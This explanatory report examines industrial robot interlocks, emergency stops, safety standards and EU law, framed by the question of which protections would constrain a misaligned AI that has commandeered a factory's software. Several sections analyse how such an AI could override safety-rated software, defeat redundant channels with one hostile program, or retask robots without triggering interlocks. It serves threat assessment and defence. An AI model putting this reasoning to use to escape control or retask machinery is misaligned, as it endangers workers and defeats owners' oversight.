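# Safety interlocks and emergency stops on industrial robots: what software can override, and whether they would limit a commandeered factory

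## Robot cells and the systems that stop them

An industrial robot is a reprogrammable arm that moves parts or tools. Factories use these arms to weld car bodies, load machine tools, paint, package and assemble. The arms move fast, carry heavy loads and reach far beyond their base, so engineers add safeguards that stop them when a person is at risk, such as interlocked gates, light curtains, emergency-stop buttons and limits on force. These safeguards are designed mostly for ordinary dangers, such as a broken part, a programming mistake or a worker who steps in at the wrong moment.

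Some arguments about AI takeover involve a commandeered factory, in which an intruder controls the software that runs the machines. If that intruder were a misaligned AI, meaning a system that pursues goals its owners never gave it, which of these protections would still work, and would any of them stop it from putting the robots to new uses? The answers can differ, because a device that reliably protects a worker's hand may not limit what the robot builds.

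OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a chapter of the technical manual that the US workplace-safety regulator writes for its inspectors, lists four main components of a robot system: the manipulator, or arm; the control system that drives it; the teach pendant, a hand-held unit for programming it; and the end-effector, the tool at its wrist, such as a gripper or a welding gun. A robot cell is one or more robots working as a unit with their tools, controllers, fixtures such as clamps, guards such as fences, and nearby conveyors and other machines.

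### From a command to a moving arm

A routine command, such as one to weld the next car body, starts on the plant network, which links a factory's scheduling system, engineering workstations and operator screens. The scheduling system sends the body type to a programmable logic controller (PLC), the industrial computer that sequences the machines in a cell or line. The PLC checks its inputs to confirm that the body has arrived and the clamps have shut, then signals the robot controller to run the program for that body type. The robot controller is a computer that turns the program into joint movements and sends these to the drive unit, the power electronics that feed current to the motors. Sensors in the joints send their positions back to the controller so that it can correct the path.

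Control systems vary between plants. OSHA notes that some robot controllers have enough capacity to run the other machines in the cell as well, and that programmers can write robot programs at remote stations. *Security Landscape for Robotics* (Shah, 2019) describes an internal network that joins the robot's components and a service network that links the robot to a company subnet, and possibly to the internet. An intruder could therefore enter the control chain at several points. An intruder who controls the PLC can choose among the robot's existing programs, and one who can write to the robot controller can replace them. A switch of program would not necessarily look like a fault, because one program may call another with different speeds and positions even in normal operation. OSHA lists this as a hazard because workers inside the robot's space may not expect the change.

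### From an open gate to a motor without power

A stop signal follows its own route, from a sensor through logic to an actuator that changes what the machine does. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), a guide from the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurance, describes these three stages of a safety function as detection, processing and switching. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on this chain working correctly when a hazard arises.

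An interlock is a device or logic that prevents hazardous motion unless a condition holds, in this case that the gate is shut. Opening the gate changes the state of a switch on the frame. Omron, which makes such switches, says the basic requirement is that the machine stop before anyone can reach the hazard. The connection between the switch and the motors varies by design. ABB's manual for the IRB 6400R, a large older robot, describes two electrical chains that run through the robot's stop devices. Every switch in both chains must be closed before drive power can reach the motors. If any switch opens, the robot loses drive power and the brakes clamp the arm.

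The *System Description* in ABB's manual shows the computer's motion commands reaching the drive unit on a separate line from the contactor, a heavy electrically operated switch that feeds the drive its power. The robot controller can keep commanding motion after the gate opens, but the arm will stay where it is. The two chains also check each other. If they differ, perhaps because a contact has stuck on one side, the motors stay off. The outline drawing includes solid-state switches, and the chains interact with the robot computer, so a buyer would have to study the full circuit diagrams to be sure that software plays no part in the stop.

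Other designs cut power inside the drive using safe torque off, which Hauke and colleagues define as a function that leaves the motor with no energy that could turn it.

Closing the gate should not restart the robot. Pilz, a German maker of safety equipment, describes interlocks as requiring a separate start command, and ABB requires a reset at the unit that caused the stop. One of OSHA's accident examples shows the danger of an automatic restart. A service worker was cleaning the reflector of a photobeam while the robot was in automatic mode. Once the reflector was clean, the sensor signaled the robot to resume, and the robot returned to its programmed path and struck the worker.

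The designer chooses which parts of a machine belong to the safety function. Hauke and colleagues give the example of a guard door that opens onto a zone with five drives, all of which halt when the door opens, though perhaps only two can hurt a person standing there. Because each component in the safety function adds to its probability of dangerous failure, they recommend including only those two and letting the other three halt "functionally", as part of normal operation. If an attacker took over the ordinary controls, a person at the door could rely only on the two drives in the safety function to stop.

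### Why safety control stands apart

Ordinary control software is large and changes often, and each change may introduce an error. Keeping safety functions separate lets fewer of those errors reach them. Hauke and colleagues report that the European standard for machine controls treats separation, in hardware and in software, as a well-tried principle for this reason. They add that complex electronics such as PLCs and microprocessors generally cannot count as well-tried components. Running two ordinary PLCs in parallel does not always help, because one surge in the power supply can make both fail, and a hostile program copied into both presumably would too. *Control systems*, guidance for process plants from the British safety regulator HSE, recommends physical separation and diverse technology against such common-mode failures, in which one cause disables several protections at once.

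Completely separating safety functions from ordinary control costs money, so engineers often put the safety functions on a safety controller and write its program in the same programming system as the ordinary one. A safety controller is a PLC or module with redundant, self-checking hardware and software certified for safety use. Hauke and colleagues accept sharing a programming system only if ordinary code never overwrites safety variables and safety signals always keep priority, which rules out combining them with ordinary signals through a logical OR.

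If S stands for "the safety function permits motion" and R for "the ordinary program requests motion", the correct link gives the motors power only when S AND R is true. The ordinary program can stop the robot at any time by withdrawing R, but it cannot restore power while S is false. With S OR R, the ordinary program could power the motors even when S is false. The protection therefore depends on the link using AND, and on the assumption that nobody hostile can rewrite S.

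Functional safety engineers grade a safety function by safety integrity level (SIL) or performance level (PL), two scales for how rarely it may fail dangerously. An owner can learn little about a deliberate attack from the failure rate of components. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots that act on learned models, describes the traditional division, in which safety deals with random faults and security with adversaries. It argues that the two now converge in such robots, since a hostile laser pulse and an unlucky reflection can cause the same failure of perception. Functional safety does give some attention to tampering. Hauke and colleagues' template for a safety specification has an entry for protecting parameters against it, one of several dozen entries.

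Most safety functions also default to a stop. A machine's safe state is the condition it must enter when a safety function acts or fails, and for a robot this usually means no power to the motors. Under the de-energisation principle, the circuit needs energy to permit motion, so a cut cable or a dead power supply stops the robot just as an open gate does. But where a drive holds up a heavy load, losing power can be dangerous, and the standard proposes separate safety functions for the cases with and without power. Some robots that share space with people stay powered while stopped, in a monitored standstill, and may resume without a reset once sensors confirm that everyone has left.

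Parts can also fail in ways that prevent a stop. A contactor's contacts can weld together and keep the current flowing, so *Guard interlock circuit*, a worked example for a safety PLC, uses a return signal from the contactor to block the next start if they have welded. Hydraulic valves that stay in one position for a long time can stick as fine dirt settles in them. Hauke and colleagues call for a strong return force and regular switching, for example at intervals of less than eight hours.

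Robot safety systems tend towards stopping the robots, so in a commandeered factory they make it easier to shut the robots down than to keep them running while others are cutting cables.

### Three classes of protection

An intruder in the software cares about what lies between the sensor and the motor, and protections fall into three classes on that basis.

A protection has *no software in the path* when wiring, relays and contacts carry the signal the whole way, which engineers call hardwired. For example, a gate switch releases a relay, which opens a contactor. Mechanical limits, such as a steel block that keeps an axis from turning further, also have no software in the path. A network message can't alter either kind of protection, so someone has to change it on site with tools.

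A protection has *safety-rated software in the path* when a safety controller, or a certified function inside the robot controller or drive, handles the signal. Rockwell Automation, an American maker of industrial controls, publishes such designs, including one that combines an interlock switch, a safety controller, safety input and output modules and a drive with safe torque off. In these designs a program processes the signal between the gate and the motor, and people with the right access can change the program or its settings. OSHA suggests checking the checksums of the safety settings, which are short values computed from those settings. A different checksum shows that a setting has changed since the last inspection, but the check does not prevent the change.

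The remaining class is *ordinary software only*. Examples are a PLC rule that no weld starts until the clamps have shut, and a speed set in the robot's program with no safety function monitoring it. Whoever controls the PLC or the robot controller controls these as well. Even an emergency stop can fall into this class, because builders can implement one in software instead of hardwiring it. Shah makes this point in discussing an experiment on a surgical robot that had a software emergency stop.

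The most easily altered part that a path needs in order to work determines the class of the whole path. If a sturdy gate switch is wired only to an ordinary PLC, the protection relies on ordinary software. A laser scanner contains a processor, so a stop that begins at one depends on safety-rated software even if relays carry the signal from there. If two independent paths can each cut the power, an intruder has to defeat both.

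Two invented workplaces show how the classes are combined. One is a fenced spot-welding cell in a car plant, where four large robots carry welding guns around a clamped car body. The mesh fence has an interlocked gate for maintenance staff and an opening where a worker loads panels. Across the opening is a light curtain, a row of beams that triggers a stop when something breaks it. The emergency-stop buttons act through hardwired relays and contactors, the gate and light curtain go through a safety controller, and the rule about the clamps is ordinary software in the PLC. The robots may move at full speed while nobody is inside. A programmer who has to work inside with the power on puts the robot in manual mode, which limits it to 250 millimetres per second, and must hold an enabling switch in its middle position for the arm to move.

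The other is an unfenced bench where a collaborative robot, one meant to work near people without a fence, hands housings to a worker who fits their covers. The robot and the worker will sometimes touch, so the arm must not strike or press hard enough to injure. OSHA describes two ways to achieve that: build an arm too light or too slow to do harm, or use sensors and safety functions to limit a more capable one. This robot is the more capable kind. Safety-rated software limits its speed and force, and its pendant has an emergency-stop button.

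Many installations are neither fully enclosed nor fully open. Control Design's trade-press article *From e-stops to collaborative robots* describes industrial robots that have no full enclosure and slow down when light curtains or scanners detect someone approaching.

### Overriding, triggering and never triggering

An AI that controlled the welding cell's software could try to override a safety function, which means keeping the robots moving when a condition for stopping them is met. How it could do this depends on the function's class. Control of the PLC is enough to override the clamp rule. To keep the robots welding with the gate open, the AI would have to alter the safety controller's program or settings, or find a flaw in the controller. Network access alone would not let it override the hardwired emergency stop.

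A safety function can also be triggered to stop a robot when nobody is in danger. Ordinary software can always withhold its request for motion, and under the de-energisation principle many disturbances will also cause a stop. Shah imagines a rival manufacturer attacking a software emergency stop to halt all of a competitor's production. Such an attack would help an AI that wanted to keep the owners from using the robots, but would be of little use to one that wanted to operate the robots itself. The owners can also trigger a stop by pressing the emergency stop button.

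New uses of the robots mostly depend on not triggering the safety function. When the gate is shut and the light curtain is clear, the safety controller permits motion, whatever program is running. The gate switch detects only the gate's position, so an AI could load a different program and run it at full speed with every interlock still working. Feng and colleagues recommend hardware safeguards that block unsafe commands during execution. Unlike a gate switch, such a device would examine the command, but a command to weld the wrong product in an empty cell may be safe and so might not be blocked.

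Some protections constrain the arm even when nobody is near. OSHA defines a limiting device as one that restricts the robot's space by stopping its motion, independently of the control program and the application programs, so the robot would stop at that limit even if a new task needed a longer reach. The bench robot's speed and force limits apply to any program it runs, so the AI would have to override them for a task that needs more of either. The welding cell is less confining while it is empty, but a person may have to go in to fit another tool at the wrist or other parts in the clamps for the new work. Opening the gate stops the robots, and if the cell follows ABB's rule, they cannot start again until somebody has reset the switch at the gate.

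## What safety standards and law require

The designer of an interlock for a robot cell must decide how reliable it has to be and then show that it is. Most of the methods for both come from IEC 61508, a standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) for safety functions that run on electrical, electronic or programmable equipment. The IEC wrote it for all industries, and committees for particular industries build narrower standards on it. *Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots* (Gleirscher, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) calls it arguably the most influential safety standard and counts ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, among its derivatives.

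### Random and systematic failures

A random failure occurs when, for example, a contactor's contacts weld together after years of switching. Engineers can't predict which contactor will fail or when, but they can measure a fairly steady failure rate across thousands of them. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in the specification, design, program or maintenance instructions. If a programmer links the gate of one cell to the drives of the next, the interlock fails every time someone opens that gate, in every cell that runs a copy of the program. Testing more copies would not produce a failure rate, because they all contain the same mistake.

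IEC 61508 treats random and systematic failures differently. For random failures, designers calculate a rate from component data and compare it with a target. For systematic failures, they follow prescribed practices for specifying, programming, reviewing and testing, which are stricter for more demanding targets. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the standard's third edition, acknowledges that the probability of systematic failures cannot in general be quantified. The draft still allows a designer to claim the numerical target for the whole function once the design meets all the requirements. The figure on a certificate therefore combines a calculation about hardware with a judgement about how carefully people worked.

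The targets come in four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function that has to act often, such as a gate interlock, the measure is the rate of dangerous failures per hour. A dangerous failure is one that leaves the function unable to act when needed, so a fault that stops the robot needlessly doesn't count. SIL 1 allows a rate between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ per hour, and each further level is ten times stricter, so SIL 4 runs from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸. The IEC does not allow claims below 10⁻⁹ for a single safety-related system, which is equivalent to one dangerous failure in about 114,000 years of operation. It regards this as the limit for relatively complex systems at present, though simple ones may do better. For functions that seldom have to act, the measure is the probability of failure when called upon, and the lowest probability that can be claimed is 10⁻⁵.

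Much ordinary control logic lies outside the standard. The standard excludes functions that can reduce the risk sufficiently on their own at an integrity level below SIL 1, and it mainly addresses harm to people and the environment. It would not normally cover the welding cell's clamp rule, which mostly protects car bodies.

The standard organises this work into a safety lifecycle. For the welding cell, a team would first identify hazards, such as an arm striking a maintenance worker. It would then write a safety requirement, such as that opening the gate must stop the arms before anyone can reach them, and assign that requirement, with a SIL, to particular equipment. Engineers build and install the hardware and software, then validate the result against the requirement. The lifecycle continues through operation, repair and modification until the cell is scrapped. The third edition adds rules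 on how independent checkers must be from the people whose work they check. An intruder's change to the safety program skips the affected phases that a legitimate change would repeat, so the SIL claimed for the function no longer has any basis.

The IEC standard does not require a machine to stop when it fails. It accepts fail-safe design as one possible approach but does not base its requirements on it. Robots tend to stop when something breaks because of how engineers design them and because of the narrower standards for machinery.

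### Malicious action and the third edition

The 2025 draft requires designers to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions, such as altering the safety program, during the hazard and risk analysis. It does not cover the precautions that would prevent unauthorised people from damaging a safety function. For those, it refers designers to IEC 62443, a separate series on the security of industrial control systems.

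The draft's scope also states that where a security assessment finds a reasonably foreseeable threat, measures against it are essential in all relevant lifecycle phases. The scope of the later version, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), repeats the exclusion but omits that sentence. According to its list of changes, security requirements are limited to the hazard and risk analysis and to references to outside guidance.

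The new edition also covers AI inside safety functions, such as a vision system that recognises people. It sorts software into technology classes according to how well existing safety methods can handle it. The draft applies to class I on its own, and to class II together with additional requirements from another document. For class III it includes only a note that designers can apply SILs to the hardware that runs the software. These provisions do not cover an AI outside the safety function that is trying to change that function.

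The third edition is not yet in force. IEC (2010) published the current second edition in April 2010. Voting on the third closes on 13 November 2026, according to its catalogue entry, and *Standards Development*, a page from the British industry group The 61508 Association, lists early 2027 as the expected publication date.

Gleirscher and colleagues found in 2020 that safety and security standards were largely isolated from each other. They describe two different approaches to risk. Safety engineers define it as the likelihood of a hazard multiplied by its severity. Security engineers start from threats and access, and they count losses such as stolen designs or a damaged reputation as well as injuries. One document meant to join the two fields, IEC TR 63069, recommends drawing a security perimeter and carrying out the safety analysis inside it. This is sensible as long as the perimeter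 keeps intruders out. In a commandeered factory, the intruder has already reached at least the ordinary controls inside the perimeter, and may have reached the safety controller too.

### Performance levels and categories

Machine builders more often use ISO 13849, an International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard that grades safety functions by performance level (PL), from PL a, the weakest, to PL e. They can use SILs instead by following IEC 62061, a machinery standard whose current version dates from March 2026 (IEC, 2026).

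Under ISO 13849, the designer first works out which performance level (PL) a safety function needs, based on whether the injury would be slight or serious, whether people are exposed seldom or often, and whether they could get out of the way. At the welding cell's maintenance gate, the injury could be fatal, workers enter rarely, and a person standing among four fast robots has little chance of dodging them, so the function needs PL d. If workers entered often, it would need PL e.

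The designer then has to show that the circuit achieves the level. Part of the answer is its category, which describes how the circuit behaves when something in it breaks:

- **Category B** uses components that suit the expected stresses. A single fault can disable the function.
- **Category 1** has the same weakness, but its well-tried components and principles make the fault less likely.
- **Category 2** adds an automatic test at intervals. The function can be lost between one test and the next.
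- **Category 3** keeps working after any single fault, usually because it has two channels. It detects some faults but not all, so several undetected ones can add up to a loss.
- **Category 4** also keeps working after a single fault, and it detects faults early enough, or tolerates enough of them, that they do not add up to a loss.

ABB's two electrical chains, which keep the motors off whenever their states differ, have the kind of structure that categories 3 and 4 describe. A circuit's performance level (PL) depends on its category, the mean time to a dangerous failure of each channel, the share of dangerous failures that the circuit's own tests detect, and evidence of measures against common-mode failures. A category B circuit can reach PL b at most, and a category 1 circuit PL c.

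SIL and PL are based on the same measure, so they can be compared directly. The last column shows how many failures to expect each year among 1,000 continuously running functions at the highest failure rate each band allows, assuming each failure is repaired promptly.

| Dangerous failures per hour | SIL | PL | Failures a year among 1,000 functions, at the weak end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | none | a | 876 |
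| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 | b | 88 |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | c | 26 |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 | d | 9 |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 | e | 0.9 |
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 4 | none | 0.09 |

### One dangerous failure in a million hours

PL d is the level to look at most closely, because the 2011 edition of ISO 10218 made it the default for a robot's safety functions, together with a category 3 structure. At the weak end of the band, a function fails dangerously at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour. A year has 8,760 hours. If the rate is constant, the probability of at least one failure in a year of continuous running is

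1 − e^(−0.000001 × 8,760) = 0.0087, or about 0.9%.

A group of 1,000 robots with one such function each, running continuously, would be expected to have about nine failures a year (1,000 × 0.00876). If they ran 4,000 hours a year, the expected number would be about four. These failures of the protection are not themselves accidents, because a failed interlock harms nobody if a test finds the fault before anyone opens the gate.

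The calculation works because random failures are independent. One robot's contactor does not weld because another's has, so a thousand robots produce a small, predictable number of failures, and the chance that all of them fail in the same week is negligible. An attacker who finds a flaw in a safety controller, however, can use it on every controller of that model. If, to take an invented figure, someone had a 1% chance each year of finding such a flaw and using it against all 1,000 robots, this would add an average of ten failures a year, about as many as chance produces. But in 99 years out of 100 it would add none, and in the remaining year it would disable all 1,000 safety functions at once, perhaps at a moment the attacker chose.

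Redundancy loses value for the same reason. If each of two channels has a 1% chance of failing in a year, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is one in 10,000. If an intruder copies a hostile program into both, the chance that both fail is close to the chance that the intruder succeeds once. The self-tests compare channels and look for stuck contacts and corrupted memory, but two channels that run the same altered program will produce matching results, so the comparison won't detect the change.

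If an intruder gets into the system, the figure remains mostly meaningful for a hardwired emergency stop, which network messages cannot alter. For a function in a safety controller, it is only a lower bound on the risk. Adding a term for attacks cannot correct it, because the likelihood of an attack depends on who wants to attack and what access they have, and neither has a stable rate that can be measured.

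### The 2025 revision of ISO 10218

IEC 61508 and ISO 13849 set out how to grade a safety function. ISO 10218 specifies which safety functions a robot needs. Part 1 covers the robot itself and is for manufacturers. Part 2 covers robot applications and cells and is mainly for integrators, the firms that combine a robot with its tools and safeguards. Other standards cover details, including ISO 13850 on emergency stops, IEC 60204-1 on the electrical equipment of machines, ISO 13855 on where to place light curtains and ISO 14119 on interlocks.

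ISO published a new edition of ISO 10218 in early 2025, the first major revision since 2011. *Warning! Explicit Content* (Nelson Shea, 2025), written by the head of the working group that produced the new edition, reports that Part 1 now requires more than 20 safety functions, up from just a few in 2011. Much of the increase makes explicit what careful readers of the old edition had already inferred, and manufacturers were already providing some of these functions. Still, Nelson Shea expected every robot manufacturer to have gaps to close. For example, manufacturers must now explain how to apply the robot's safety functions, including its speed limit, to the motion of external axes, such as a track that carries the whole robot.

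The longer list lets the robot detect and stop more kinds of dangerous motion, but it also makes the security of the robot's safety settings more important. Functions such as a monitored speed limit or a restricted working zone usually run as safety-rated software, with settings that an integrator enters and an intruder could try to change.

*ISO 10218-1:2025*, a summary from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), lists the other main changes to Part 1, which now divides robots into Class I and Class II and sets different functional safety requirements for each. Class I covers small robots with little capacity to injure, and the standard includes a test of the maximum force they can exert. The car plant's welding robots clearly belong in Class II. The bench robot probably does too, because it is harmless only while its safety functions limit its speed and force.

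The revision also absorbs ISO/TS 15066, formerly a separate document on robots that work near people, and adds requirements for cybersecurity "to the extent that it applies to industrial robot safety". These requirements cover an attack that disables a speed limit while a worker is within reach, but they do not clearly cover one that leaves every safety function alone and has the robots make something else.

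Part 2 is more relevant to new uses because of how it defines a robot application. Nelson Shea explains that the term covers the tool at the wrist, the intended use, the task program and the workpiece, and that a robot cell is an application with safeguards that protect people. By that definition, an intruder who gives the welding robots a different program and different parts has created a new application, and its risks need a new assessment. The standard makes people responsible for that assessment and does not call for a device that compares the running program with the intended use and stops the robot when they differ.

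One option in Part 1 could weaken a physical barrier. Robots have a mode selector that switches between automatic running and slower manual operation. According to ANSI, the selector should lock in each position, for example with a removable key, but manufacturers may instead restrict access by other means, such as access codes. Someone has to stand at the robot to turn a key. Whether a code also ensures that someone is there depends on how the robot controller checks it.

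The United States adopted the revision on 29 October 2025, when the Association for Advancing Automation (A3), an industry group, published ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025. It reproduces both parts of ISO 10218 in full and replaces the American edition of 2012. ANSI lists Part 2 at 223 pages, up from 72. A third part sets requirements for the companies that use robot cells. Robotics 24/7's *A3 releases Part 3 of ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 Robot Safety Standard* explains that A3 developed it in the United States because ISO standards do not address users. The ISO standards therefore leave a gap in other countries, since the user controls who has the passwords and keys once the integrator has left.

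### The EU Machinery Regulation

Protecting safety software will become a legal duty in the European Union on 20 January 2027, when *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, confirms the date in its notice *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). Some older guides give 14 January, the date in the Regulation before it was corrected.

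The main provision is a section of its technical annex titled "Protection against corruption". Manufacturers must identify the software and data that are critical to meeting the safety requirements, and protect them adequately against accidental or intentional corruption. The machine must be able to show at any time which software it needs to operate safely. It must also collect evidence of any intervention in its software or configuration, legitimate or not. Connecting another device to the machine, directly or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation.

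A second section requires control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties leading to a hazardous situation", where the risks make this appropriate. A log of interventions and of uploaded versions of safety software must cover the five years after each upload. Its stated purpose is to let a national authority check compliance, so it is more useful to investigators after an incident than to operators during one.

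Like an emergency-stop device, software sold on its own counts as a safety component under the rules if it performs a safety function.

All of these duties concern hazards, which the annex defines as potential sources of injury or damage to health. The preamble limits the measures against malicious third parties to protecting the safety of the product and leaves the rest of cybersecurity to other laws. Manufacturers must therefore guard against an intruder altering the safety controller so that the robots run with the gate open, but an intruder who runs a new program in a closed, empty cell may not create a hazardous situation.

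One clause goes further, requiring that control systems of machines with "self-evolving behaviour", designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy, not cause the machine to act beyond its defined task and movement space. This is the closest any of these rules comes to a ban on retasking. It would be relevant to a robot that learns new actions on the job. An ordinary welding robot that repeats a stored program has no such behaviour, and it would be hard to argue that it gains any when an outside AI starts sending it programs.

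The Regulation also covers "substantial modification" of a machine, including by digital means. A change counts as substantial if the manufacturer did not foresee it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it therefore calls for either new guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. Whoever makes such a change has to carry out a new conformity assessment, the procedure for demonstrating that a machine meets the requirements. A new program would not count if existing safeguards can handle the risks it creates.

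In January 2026, industry groups asked the European Commission to postpone the section on corruption and the rule on logs until 11 December 2027, so that both would apply together with the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products (CECIMO, *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation*, 2026). The groups argued that the requirements were unclear and that the supporting standards would not arrive until late 2026. EUROGIP's account of the amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 mentions no delay. The amendments concern AI. Machines will no longer fall directly under the technical obligations of the EU's AI Act for high-risk systems, and the Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules.

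### Who has to comply, and with which machines

The Regulation is the only law among the texts described here. The IEC describes its publications as recommendations, and ISO's standards are also voluntary. These standards gain force when a customer writes them into a contract, a regulator refers to them or an insurer insists on them. In the EU, a machine built to a "harmonised" standard, one the Commission has formally recognised for this purpose, is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), an article by the software company Gofore, notes that IEC 61508 is not harmonised.

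The Regulation mainly binds manufacturers, but importers and distributors have lesser duties. A factory that builds a cell for its own use counts as a manufacturer and must meet the same requirements before starting it up. Nelson Shea warns that many end users buy the equipment and assemble it themselves without realising that Part 2 of ISO 10218 applies to integration, whoever does it.

No US federal rule deals specifically with industrial robots. OSHA enforces general rules on guarding machines and a general duty on employers to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards. The robot safety standard R15.06 is voluntary, though an inspector can point to it as evidence that the industry recognises a hazard and knows how to reduce it. The employer's duty concerns the safety of workers, so a robot cell that is safe to stand beside could satisfy it even if the cell is easy to reprogram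 from the plant network.

The EU's requirements on corrupted software will cover only products that enter its market from 20 January 2027. Machines that entered earlier fall under the 2006 Directive, as the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) notes, and the Regulation does not require their owners to add protection later. Robots commonly stay in service for a decade or more, so cells designed to the 2011 edition of ISO 10218 will probably outnumber newer ones for years. That edition is still usable, though Nelson Shea expected it to be withdrawn in spring 2027.

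Even a machine that falls under the newest rules may differ from its paperwork. Manufacturers of many kinds of machinery assess conformity themselves, without an outside body. A claim of compliance with IEC 61508 holds only for the environment the designers intended, which may not have included a company network connection added later. Maintenance staff replace parts, integrators adjust zones and speeds, and an operator may have taped over a gate switch. To find out what protects a particular cell today, someone has to open the cabinet, trace the wiring, compare the safety program with the validated version, and test the stops.

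## Emergency stops, resets and power isolation

In the welding cell, that tracing could begin at the red emergency stop button beside the loading opening. The emergency stop is the simplest of the cell's safety functions, and it relies on a person to notice that something is wrong. Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops* gathers answers from staff at four makers of control equipment. They paraphrase the standards, and their companies sell the parts, but they agree on most of the engineering. One of them, a product manager at Omron, describes a complete circuit.

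### From the button to the brakes

The emergency stop button holds two pairs of contacts, each in its own circuit. While the button is out, both pairs are closed and a small current runs through each. Pressing the button drives a rigid plunger that forces both pairs apart, which engineers call direct opening. Contacts that stay closed for years can stick or weld, and a spring might not separate them, but the plunger pushes them apart with the full force of the person's hand. The button then latches, so the contacts stay open after the person lets go.

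Both currents run to a safety relay, whose output contacts stay closed only while both currents flow. Those outputs energise the coils of two contactors wired in series on the motor's supply. When the button opens its circuits, the relay's contacts open, the coils lose their current, and springs pull the contactors open, which cuts power to the motor. A robot's joint brakes are usually spring-applied and need current to release, so the loss of power also locks the arm.

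If one of the two contactors welds shut, the other still breaks the supply. The Omron circuit also has a return signal that blocks a restart when a contactor has welded, so the fault is detected at the first stop after it happens, before the other contactor has had much chance to weld too.

Safety devices can also carry a test pulse, which shows that the wires are intact and the contacts closed. Control Design's *How to design emergency stops for machine uptime and operator safety* (2025) describes this as continuous monitoring that the device will work when someone needs it, which slightly overstates what the pulse can detect. If the contact block comes loose from the back of the button, pressing the button does nothing, yet the pulse still looks normal unless the maker has added a contact that opens when the block falls off. Someone therefore has to press the button now and then to check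 that it works.

Network access alone cannot override this hardwired stop, provided that the integrator ran the coils only through the relay. But it stops only the machines that the button controls. A button in the welding cell may leave the next cell and the conveyor running, so a person trying to halt a whole line may have to press several buttons.

### Stopping under power and stopping without it

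IEC 60204-1 and its American counterpart, NFPA 79 from the National Fire Protection Association, define three stop categories by what happens to motor power. These are unrelated to the circuit categories B to 4 of ISO 13849. Mitsubishi Electric's contributor to the Control Design article matches each stop category to a function inside a modern drive.

| Stop category | What happens | Drive function | Allowed for an emergency stop |
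|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Motor power goes at once and the machine coasts or brakes mechanically | Safe torque off | Yes |
| 1 | The drive slows the motor, then motor power goes | Safe stop 1 | Yes |
| 2 | The drive slows the motor and keeps it powered | Safe stop 2 | No |

A Category 0 stop, which cuts power immediately, is often not the safest option. Phoenix Contact's contributor gives the example of a large spinning drum or a fast flywheel, which would keep turning for a long time if its motor lost power. Braking it with the motor before removing power is better. A fast robot arm with a heavy welding gun has a milder form of the same problem, because its mechanical brakes have to absorb all the energy.

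Safe stop 1 relies on the ordinary part of the drive to do the braking. In the basic version, safe torque off follows after a preset delay, whatever the motor has done by then. If the tip of the arm is moving at 2 metres per second and the delay is half a second, braking evenly over that time stops it in half a metre. If the drive fails to brake and the speed stays constant, the tip travels a full metre before the torque is removed, and further if hostile commands speed it up. Mitsubishi Electric's drives can also monitor the deceleration, which detects such a failure early. Without monitoring, an intruder in the ordinary controls could make a stop longer and more dangerous to somebody nearby, but could not keep the torque on past the delay.

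ISO 13850 requires the emergency stop to override all other functions and operations, and the machine may restart only after someone has reset it by hand. A category 2 stop does not qualify as an emergency stop because the motor keeps its power and nothing extra prevents a restart. The button must be red on yellow, easy to hit, unguarded, and present at every operator station, so anybody in the building can use it without a password.

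Under the standard, an emergency stop is a complementary measure and cannot replace a fence or a light curtain, because it does not keep people away from the danger and someone has to reach the button in time.

### How software got into the path

In the Control Design article, contributors seem to disagree about whether an emergency stop can be software. The one from EAO, which makes buttons, says it has to be a physical switch. Omron's says the standards rule out touchscreen buttons. Phoenix Contact's thinks a screen could qualify if it belonged to a safety network with a fail-safe PLC behind it, though he knows of no product that would allow it. Much of the disagreement disappears once the device a person presses is distinguished from the path that carries its signal. The device is still a physical button nearly everywhere, but the path may contain a great deal of software.

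In the 1990s IEC 60204-1 and NFPA 79 required a category 0 emergency stop to consist of hardwired electromechanical parts and not to rely on electronic logic or a network. Revisions in the first half of the 2000s, including the 2005 edition of IEC 60204-1, allowed electronics that met the functional-safety standards. Practice changed at about the same time. *Machine Safety Update*, a 2006 trade article in Control Design, describes engineers replacing relay-based designs with programmable ones to meet tighter budgets. It quotes an Ontario controls manager who had evaluated several approaches for a new line and thought a safety PLC was clearly the best.

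In a current design of this kind, the button's two contacts are wired to a safety input module. The module sends their state to a safety controller over a safety network protocol, whose receivers treat a late or damaged message as a reason to stop. When the button is pressed, the contacts still physically open, but software determines what happens next, with the controller commanding the drives to remove torque.

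Safe torque off doesn't need software, although Mitsubishi Electric's contributor calls it a software-based solution. A drive turns a motor by switching transistors on and off in a pattern that produces a rotating magnetic field. Safe torque off blocks the switching signals, so the drive can no longer produce that field. His table describes an internal circuit doing this in response to an external signal. A plain relay can supply that signal through a pair of wires, in which case the path may contain no software. If the signal arrives over a network, safe torque off is exposed to any weaknesses in the network and the safety controller. A buyer can't tell from the words "safe torque off" on a data sheet how the signal is delivered.

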